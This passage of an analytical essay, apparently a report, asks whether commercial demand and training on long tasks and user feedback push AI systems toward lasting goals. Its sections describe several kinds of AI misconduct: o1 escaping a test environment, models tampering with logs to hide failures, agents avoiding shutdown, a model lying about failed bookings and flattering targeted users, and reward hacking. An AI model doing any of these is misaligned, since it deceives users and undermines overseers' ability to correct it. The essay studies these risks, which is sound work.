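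Developers now mostly build large general models and adapt them to many tasks, so a system that translates a page may also be able to write software and plan a business. Drexler's distinction between what a system can do and what it pursues still holds, even though systems no longer lack abilities unrelated to their task. Drexler also accepted that people would want some systems that plan and act in the world, and that combinations of services could accidentally produce dangerous agents.

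Barak and Edelman divide AI by how far ahead its goals reach. Designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification is short-term work, because people can judge the result on its own merits, while running a company for ten years is long-term work. They are willing to assume that AI with long-term goals will exist, but deny that it would dominate everything else, because it would compete with people assisted by excellent short-term AI. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against an entirely AI-run firm, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage.

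One reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. Elaborate weather models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple rules do, but they are hardly better for a day several months away. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If long-term leadership depended mainly on raw information processing, they argue, chief executives would come from the very top of the range. But companies also choose leaders for experience and connections, and differences among Swedish men are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

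Their technical argument concerns reinforcement learning. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task of $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches the reward is

$$(1-p)^H.$$

With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts succeed over 100 steps, but only about 0.004% succeed over 1,000, so the system almost never receives the signal it needs to learn. This difficulty shrinks as models improve. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1%, the success rate over 1,000 steps rises to about 37%. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now routinely use it to train models on software tasks with many steps.

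Barak and Edelman also argue that a system trained on short tasks will not usually acquire long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer trained with a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. In use, it also writes the tests for its own later work. It could do badly on one task by planting a faulty test that would make all its later tasks easier. They think it wouldn't, because training optimised its result on each task separately, not its total over many tasks. This seems right, but it depends on what developers choose to reward. A developer that scored a month of work as a single task would lose the protection. Barak and Edelman allow that long-term goals might appear by accident even with short tasks, and Paul Christiano replied that attempts to train away cheating could produce them.

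Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would avoid making the central system an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. It could help with research, including on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents that others build, for instance by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm so that other software can block it.

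Bengio agrees with Karnofsky, Drexler, Barak and Edelman that AI can be useful without being an agent, but he is much more worried about current AI development. He attributes the danger to current training methods and to the leading companies' focus on general-purpose agents. His argument therefore supports the objection that using a model doesn't give it goals, but it offers no assurance that models will lack them. Developers of safer designs also have to compete for customers, many of whom will pay more for a system that can finish a job without supervision.

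### How goal-directed a system has to be

A system can have some tendency towards an outcome without pursuing it relentlessly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that much of the case for catastrophe doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

The relentless kind of system is a utility maximiser. It assigns a number, or utility, to every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such a system has a use for almost any resource, so it comes into conflict with others even if their aims look compatible. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy them both, but they come into conflict when there is only enough energy for one of the projects.

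But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so every real system falls short. Grace describes a range that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along would keep a room at 68 degrees by renovating the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably, but would not look for strange new ways to tidy or change itself into something that tidied more single-mindedly.

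The same could be true of systems that do more sophisticated work. An AI that helps run Walmart might forecast demand and plan a strategy because people who run Walmart do those things. That wouldn't mean it would take over a government if doing so would raise profits. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who follow predictable rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means. Buyers of AI may have the same preference, although they will tolerate too much goal-directedness if other people suffer the side effects.

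This is a serious gap in any argument that goes straight from "useful" to "power-seeking". But nobody knows where along the range danger begins, and it may not be only near the far end. Grace thinks that people may not be very far along the range, yet still finds them close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming. People have taken over countries despite missing most opportunities to gain power.

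### What coherence theorems prove

Some theorists have argued that weakly goal-directed systems would become more strongly goal-directed over time, because inconsistent preferences can lead to losses. For example, someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples might pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for an orange, and a third to swap the orange for an apple. They would then have the fruit they started with and three pennies less. They argue that a capable system would notice losses like these and correct whatever caused them, until it behaved as a utility maximiser.

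The best-known theorem behind this is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It concerns preferences between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities, and it assumes four things:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
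- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The theorem proves that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, there is some function $u$ such that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when

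$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that A and B give to outcome $x_i$.

The theorem is a strong mathematical result, but it places almost no limits on $u$. An agent could value finishing today's translation and nothing that happens afterwards. Drexler points out that a system that never acts meets the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does any system that acts only once, because it has no second choice to conflict with the first. The theorem also doesn't show that training produces systems with preferences of this kind.

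If outcomes can include the whole history of what a system does, any behaviour maximises something. Let $u$ be 1 for every history in which the system responds to each situation as it actually does, and 0 for every other history. The system then maximises $u$. The same construction works for a rock and for the person who keeps paying to swap fruit. Karnofsky made the same point about Google Maps, noting that one could fit a utility function to its actions even though no such function drives the program. Such a description is useless for prediction, because one has to know what the system will do before one can write the description.

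To make an informative claim, we have to limit $u$ to simple facts about the world, such as a bank balance, and then check whether $u$ predicts what the system does in new situations. Barak and Edelman similarly define a system as having a goal if trying to achieve that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions, allowing for other constraints and objectives. Whether a given AI has goals in this sense depends on its behaviour, so no theorem can settle the question in advance.

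A defender of the coherence argument can reply that people will build systems to achieve simple things in the world. A trading system that bought and sold in circles would lose its owner's money, so the owner would have it fixed. That creates some pressure towards consistency, at least about money. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it reliably leads to a maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to both bananas and oranges, prefers either of those to pears, and prefers pears to apples. To fix a conflict about oranges, it lowers their value to that of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is no more consistent than before.

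Researchers would have to measure whether real systems become more consistent, and how quickly. Any such change would come from developers correcting a system or from the system altering itself, not from an increase in the number of users.

### A route planner, a chatbot and a coding agent

Some scholars think it is a mistake to call any software an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves the word for beings that plan ahead, act on intentions, and regulate and reflect on their own conduct. Margaryan does not think AI qualifies, and would call it a tool that people should keep firmly under their control. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, so it makes no sense to measure how much of it a model contains. They also suspect that companies want the public to see their software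 as an agent because this may make it easier to shift the blame when the software causes harm.

The warning about blame is a good one, and a coding agent's behaviour doesn't excuse the firm that sold it. But the risk of misaligned superintelligence depends on what systems do. A system that kept finding ways around its operators' restrictions would be just as hard to stop if everyone called it a tool.

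*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities involved in agency: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to actions, choosing between them, planning and monitoring progress, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so the paper draws no single line between agents and non-agents, and a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a very limited agent. The comparison below uses some of these capacities along with the earlier definitions.

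| | Route planner | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does with its result | Displays a route | Displays a reply | Changes files and runs programs |
| Simplest explanation of its behaviour | It searches for the best-scoring route | It usually produces a reply that suits the request | It is trying to complete the task |
| What happens when its first attempt fails | It searches again if the driver asks | It tries again if the user asks | It looks for another method |
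| Planning and checking over many steps | None beyond the route | Little beyond the conversation | Extensive |
| Source of its objective | The driver | The user and developer | The user and developer |

The coding agent is clearly goal-directed within its task. If software it needs is missing, it may install a substitute, or write its own if that fails. The route planner is not goal-directed in this sense, although it evaluates far more options than a person would.

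XiaoIce, a chatbot Drexler describes, is harder to classify. Its training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going for as long as possible. It only displays text, so by Karnofsky's test it looks like a tool. But a chatbot that found new ways to keep each person talking would be pushing towards an outcome by influencing the user's behaviour. That tendency would come from its training and would be present with its first user.

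The chatbot and the coding agent may also have identical weights. A customer who moves a model from a chat window into a scaffold and gives it a task has made a goal-directed system without training anything. Deployment can therefore give a model a goal in the sense that an employer gives a worker a job. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most AI systems' final goals, while the systems choose the intermediate steps. A user's task doesn't make a system misaligned, but training may have left it with a disposition, such as hiding failures or resisting correction, that affects how it carries out the task.

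### The next model

The objection defeats the simplest version of the claim that deployment is dangerous. Use alone doesn't give a model goals, apart from objectives that build up in prompts and stored notes. A model doesn't become misaligned because it is popular or because firms rely on it. More users may expose a fault that testers missed, but the fault was already in the weights.

Deployment can still affect the next set of weights, because the separation between learning and acting that Drexler describes does not stop developers from learning from use. Self-driving cars, for example, need not learn individually. Their developer can collect the experience of the whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, and train the next version on it.

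Suppose two developers release the same model. The first has already decided how to train the model's successor and keeps to that plan whatever customers do, so having a million users doesn't affect the successor's goals. The second sees that customers pay most for work that needs no supervision, so it trains the successor on longer tasks, rewards it for the final result, and includes examples from customers' projects. The second developer's successor may pursue objectives much more persistently than the first's, even though no customer changed the weights of the model they were using.

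## How demand for autonomous work produces agents

When developers train a model to work without supervision, they usually do so because customers will pay for it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that this pressure is hard to escape, and that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. Branwen gives two reasons why buyers and engineers want agents. Agents are worth more to buyers because they act, and they learn better because they can choose their own data and computations.

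### Why buyers pay more for agents

People usually want directions so they can reach a destination, and many would rather not drive. Advice is useful only when someone acts on it, which takes a person's time. As AI gets faster, that time becomes a larger share of the total time a task takes.

Suppose a job has twenty steps. The AI needs a minute for each, and a person needs another minute to approve the result. The job takes 40 minutes with approvals and 20 without. If the AI becomes ten times as fast and the person doesn't speed up, the job takes 22 minutes with approvals and 2 without. Removing the approvals made the job twice as fast before, and now makes it eleven times as fast.

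People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, a growing share of wins came from exploiting the human opponent's mistakes, some of which were slips of the mouse.

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, while Drexler expected specialised services to win commercially despite the advantages of agents. High-speed trading, one of Branwen's examples, shows how both could be partly right. A trading firm can't have a person approve each order, but its program can do little except place orders within limits the firm sets. Commercial pressure mainly discourages buyers from approving every step, and they can stop doing so while still restricting what the system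 can do.

### Why agents can learn more

Branwen's other reason is that a system can learn from fewer samples if it chooses them itself. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical starts to decompose, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. It needs roughly 1,000 samples if they were stored at random temperatures. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test 50 degrees, rule out half the range, test the middle of what remains, and repeat, finishing after 10 samples. In general, choosing reduces the number of samples from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error as a share of the range.

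AlphaGo, a more famous case, learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

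This is a good argument that the most capable systems will make choices while they learn and compute, but many of the choices on Branwen's list are harmless. A system can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to think, or which examples to train on without pursuing anything in the outside world. Language models also learned much of what they know by predicting text that people had already written.

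That training is less tool-like than it sounds, because the people who wrote the text were agents. Branwen considered the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, proved good at imitating an agent. More recently, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

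### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that, for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn a very capable tool into an agent that pursues it. When someone asks the tool for the best plan using the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff. The plan might not include this step explicitly, but it might lead people to consult the tool constantly and follow its advice, which would have much the same effect.

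One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that the tool could suggest building an agent and then stop. This seems right, but Armstrong goes further and describes the tool as motivated to have people convert it into an agent. A tool can rank a plan first without wanting it carried out. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to clear a backlog of software bugs may well be told to use a coding agent, and that may be good advice.

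Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems sensible at the time. This is closer to what has happened since, and it did not require a scheming tool.

### From one answer to an unattended agent

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice when a customer uses a coupon. A programmer pastes the faulty code into a chatbot, which replies with a revised version. The programmer runs the tests, sees one fail, pastes in the error message and asks again. The model supplied some good code, but the programmer decided what to look at, noticed the failure and decided to try again.

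Then the shop puts the same model in a scaffold, a program that opens the files the model requests and sends back the error whenever a test fails. At first the programmer approves every action. After a few weeks, the programmer lets the agent run unattended during lunch. The model's weights haven't changed, and much of the agent's persistence now comes from the scaffold's loop.

A model that learned mainly to give good single replies often does badly at this. It goes round in circles, loses track of what it has tried, or announces success too early. Customers will pay more for an agent that can finish the job while they do something else, so the developer trains for that. It collects thousands of software faults with tests that show whether a repair works, lets the model attempt each one many times, and scores each attempt at the end. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the developer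 then moves the weights in the direction

$$(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's final score, $b$ is the average score for that task, $H$ is the number of steps, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $x_t$ is everything the model has received by then. The expression after the summation sign is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely. If an attempt scores above average, training makes every action in it more likely, including an early decision to read the tax rules before editing the code.

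Training a model to work autonomously rewards planning and persistence, even if the developer doesn't ask for either. If each repair has a 30% chance of working, a model that gives up after one try succeeds 30% of the time, while one that tries up to five times succeeds 83% of the time. Training gives higher scores to attempts that continue after a failure, which makes the next model more likely to continue.

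The shop can now let the scaffold start a session whenever a customer reports a fault. The agent reproduces the fault, fixes it, runs the tests and releases the new version, even at night. If the agent fails, the record of the session may be turned into a training task for a later model.

OpenAI also wants autonomous AI for its own research, and intends to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company already had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to train models on long tasks even if it sold nothing, though outside demand adds money and a much wider range of work.

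### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided comes from METR, which explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

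$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is how long a person takes and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter of $h$.

A five-hour horizon describes task difficulty. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, if it finishes at all. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every five-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

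In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours. METR then began to run out of hard enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026 took people eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

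*METR Time Horizons*, an earlier forum post, had found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

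Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks from staff without human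 help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure badly overestimate how well agents do real work. A projection for September 2026 put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on another index rather than measured directly by METR, and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and an agent that needs help with one in five short tasks is poorly suited to working alone for a week.

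The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) judged that long autonomous work was not yet feasible. That judgement is now out of date. Agents can do work unaided that would take a person days, if the task is well specified and a computer can check the result, though they are much less reliable on other tasks.

### How much autonomy people grant

An AI agent's abilities can differ widely from how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. But the length exceeded by only one stretch of work in a thousand nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

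The increase stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent or found harder work for it. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users were more cautious.

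New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better way to supervise. On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, 73% of the actions that agents took through their tools appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 67% for complex work and 87% for simple work.

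These figures come from one company, are nearly a year old, and rely on Claude's classifications. Evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose fivefold in half a year, and that users increasingly ran several agents at once. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June. About a fifth were office workers rather than developers, and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of developers. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of a sample of individual users had given Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. This figure measures what users requested and doesn't show whether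 Codex completed the work.

Agents have since reached people who never write software. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The number of accounts is a weak measure of use, since some people will set up an agent and never give it anything important to do. But these products show that demand now extends beyond finishing a job to looking after someone's affairs, a task with no obvious end.

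### Assigned tasks and lasting aims

Nothing so far shows that an agent has aims of its own. The agent that repairs the shop's tax calculation does so because someone asked it to, and tomorrow it may work just as persistently on shortening the delivery form. Training on many such tasks could make a system generally good at whatever it is asked to do, but such a system need not have any aims between requests.

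*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Both systems were goal-directed within their tasks, since they found new means when the obvious ones failed. But people had set their goals, and neither example shows a system carrying a goal from one task into the next.

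An assigned aim could still be dangerous if the task never ends. A superintelligent agent told to keep a shop running would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even with no other aim, because the shop would stop too. Barak and Edelman's argument about short tasks implies that the danger depends heavily on how much work developers score at once. If they score a month of running the shop as a single task, training favours actions that improve results weeks later, which could include keeping its access and avoiding shutdown.

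Buyers also push against this, because they want an agent that finishes the job but stops when told and doesn't spend the company's money on its own initiative. An agent that kept working after its owner cancelled the task would soon lose customers. But a score based only on the finished task doesn't reward stopping. In the calculation above, an attempt that stops to ask a question gets the same zero as one that gives up, unless the developer provides someone to answer or gives credit for asking.

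Developers can train agents to check with people, and there is some evidence that it works. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. So an agent that is capable of long tasks can still check with people. However, this evidence comes from ordinary work, where the agent lost nothing by stopping, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

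A more direct test would train one copy of a model on hour-long tasks and another on month-long tasks, with the same total amount of training. Researchers would then tell both copies to stop halfway through a new job, or leave them with spare money and access after finishing one. If the copy trained on month-long tasks more often kept working, or spent the money in ways nobody had requested, that would be good evidence that long tasks produce broader aims. If both copies stopped, the result would be reassuring but less conclusive, because a capable model might recognise the test.

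## How feedback from use can select for unwanted aims

Task length helps shape a model's aims, but a model can also acquire unwanted aims from a score that misses part of what people care about. Once a system is in use, customers' ratings, purchases and complaints can feed into that score. Paul Christiano described where this might lead in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that rejects the usual picture of a single malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

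### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments on him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no one can quickly measure whether he decided well. Similarly, police forces can reduce reported crime more easily than they can prevent crime.

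AI could widen this gap by testing far more strategies than people can. A police chief who wants fewer complaints might think of two or three ways to discourage them, while an AI searching for anything that lowers the number could find hundreds. People would notice some of this and improve the measures. But Christiano expects these fixes to eventually become too complicated for people, who would then hand that work to AI as well, and that AI would again pursue something measurable. People might get richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. This is close to passive loss of control, since it doesn't require any of the systems to seek power.

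The rest of the essay is about systems that do seek power. Training tries out a huge number of policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own sake could also score well if it took into account that good scores lead to deployment. As in Carlsmith's argument, it would have a reason to behave well during tests. Christiano imagines such systems doing useful work for years and turning against people only when a war or some other disaster has left society too weak to recover.

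Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. It might find them often, because many different goals give a capable system a reason to seek influence, while few goals match the intended one. But training makes small changes to policies that already work, so a system might be doing roughly what people want before it is capable enough to gain anything by seeking influence. The essay contains no experiments that could settle the question.

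### How short tasks could produce long-term aims

Barak and Edelman's argument that short tasks don't usually produce long-term aims challenges this picture. Christiano agreed with much of it, including the claim that AI would be best at short, well-defined work, and put his own estimate of the danger at only 10–20%. But he described how people could create long-term aims by accident while trying to fix a short-term problem. His example was an AI that writes software for a business:

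1. The business judges the AI by results. It could ask people to read the code and the AI's explanation of it, but it learns more by running the code and watching what happens in the first hour.
2. Some versions of the AI score well by tampering with the evidence. Their code hides errors, alters logs or fakes users' reports.
3. People discover some of the tampering much later, perhaps because customers never came back. They label those cases as failures and train on them.
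4. Training removes the kinds of tampering that people discovered. The versions that survive are either honest or tamper only where nobody will look.

A system that tampers only where nobody will look has to consider what people might find out months later. It then has something like a long-term aim, even though every task it received was short. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern. Here, the system learns to avoid only the bad behavior that people eventually notice, when the developer wanted it to avoid all bad behavior.

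Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 candidate policies, 90 tamper carelessly, 5 tamper with long foresight and 5 are honest. In each round, people catch half of the remaining careless policies, and training removes them.

| Rounds of correction | Careless | Foresighted | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
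| 10 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

After five rounds, fewer than three of the 90 careless policies remain, but a policy chosen at random from the survivors is as likely to be a foresighted tamperer as an honest one. The developer sees the number of offenders fall by 97% and may wrongly conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

If $c$, $f$ and $h$ are the starting numbers of careless, foresighted and honest policies, the honest share after $n$ rounds is

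$$\frac{h}{h+f+c/2^n},$$

which approaches $h/(h+f)$. Further rounds can't improve on that limit. With 9 honest policies and 1 foresighted one, the limit would be 90% instead of 50%, so the outcome depends heavily on how common honesty was at the start.

The outcome also depends on how easily a system can learn honesty, because real training changes policies as well as discarding them. If correction eventually makes four fifths of the 90 careless policies honest and the rest foresighted, 77% of all the policies end up honest. If it makes only one fifth of them honest, 23% do. Honesty may well be easier to learn, since leaving the logs alone is a simple rule, while successful concealment requires predicting future investigations. But honesty lowers the score whenever the true result is bad and tampering would have gone unnoticed. Nobody has measured the real proportions.

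Barak would reduce the danger by dividing the work among several AIs. One would propose a feature and name the metric it should improve, another would write the code, and a third would test it. Each would have its own objective that people could understand. Developers could also avoid training a system on the results of its own deployed work, so that training gave it no reason to influence those results. Christiano was fairly optimistic about arrangements like this, but he compared them to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today. The AI that tests the code might exaggerate faults to get credit for finding them. If people discovered the exaggeration later and trained the tester on what they found, they would also push it toward longer-term aims.

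Christiano also suggested that a long-term aim could survive training without any late corrections. A system that acquired such an aim by chance would have a reason to score well, because a good score would stop training from changing the aim. He gave about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve. Edelman found it plausible but speculative, and doubted that such a system would score best. A system that simply pursues the task can improve at it over many training attempts, while one with another aim has to work out each time how doing the task well would serve that aim. Customers have little effect on whether an aim survives this way, whereas late corrections depend on somebody using the system and finding out what went wrong.

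### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's training score comes from users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered therapy, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

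The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when a user wanted to hear that these were fine.

Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of simulated therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model. An average over all users would almost completely miss this kind of fault.

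The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

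This resembles the last step of Christiano's argument, because filtering out obvious tampering left a subtler form that still earned approval. But the training covered only one or two turns ahead. When Williams and colleagues extended it to as many as ten steps, it became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The users were also artificial, and the researchers designed some to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to deceive particular people, but not that the model acquired an aim that lasts beyond the conversation.

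OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

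Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. But the measures in that user trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to score well on them.

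By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The episode shows that feedback from users can probably push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want, though OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also shows that a developer can act quickly when a fault is obvious to millions of people, but a model that flattered only the most gullible 2% of users might have stayed in use much longer.

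### When cheating spreads into wider misbehaviour

Customers' work can also supply flawed training tasks. If a model can fool a programming task's tests, training on that task will reinforce reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model could learn much more from such tasks than how to fool tests.

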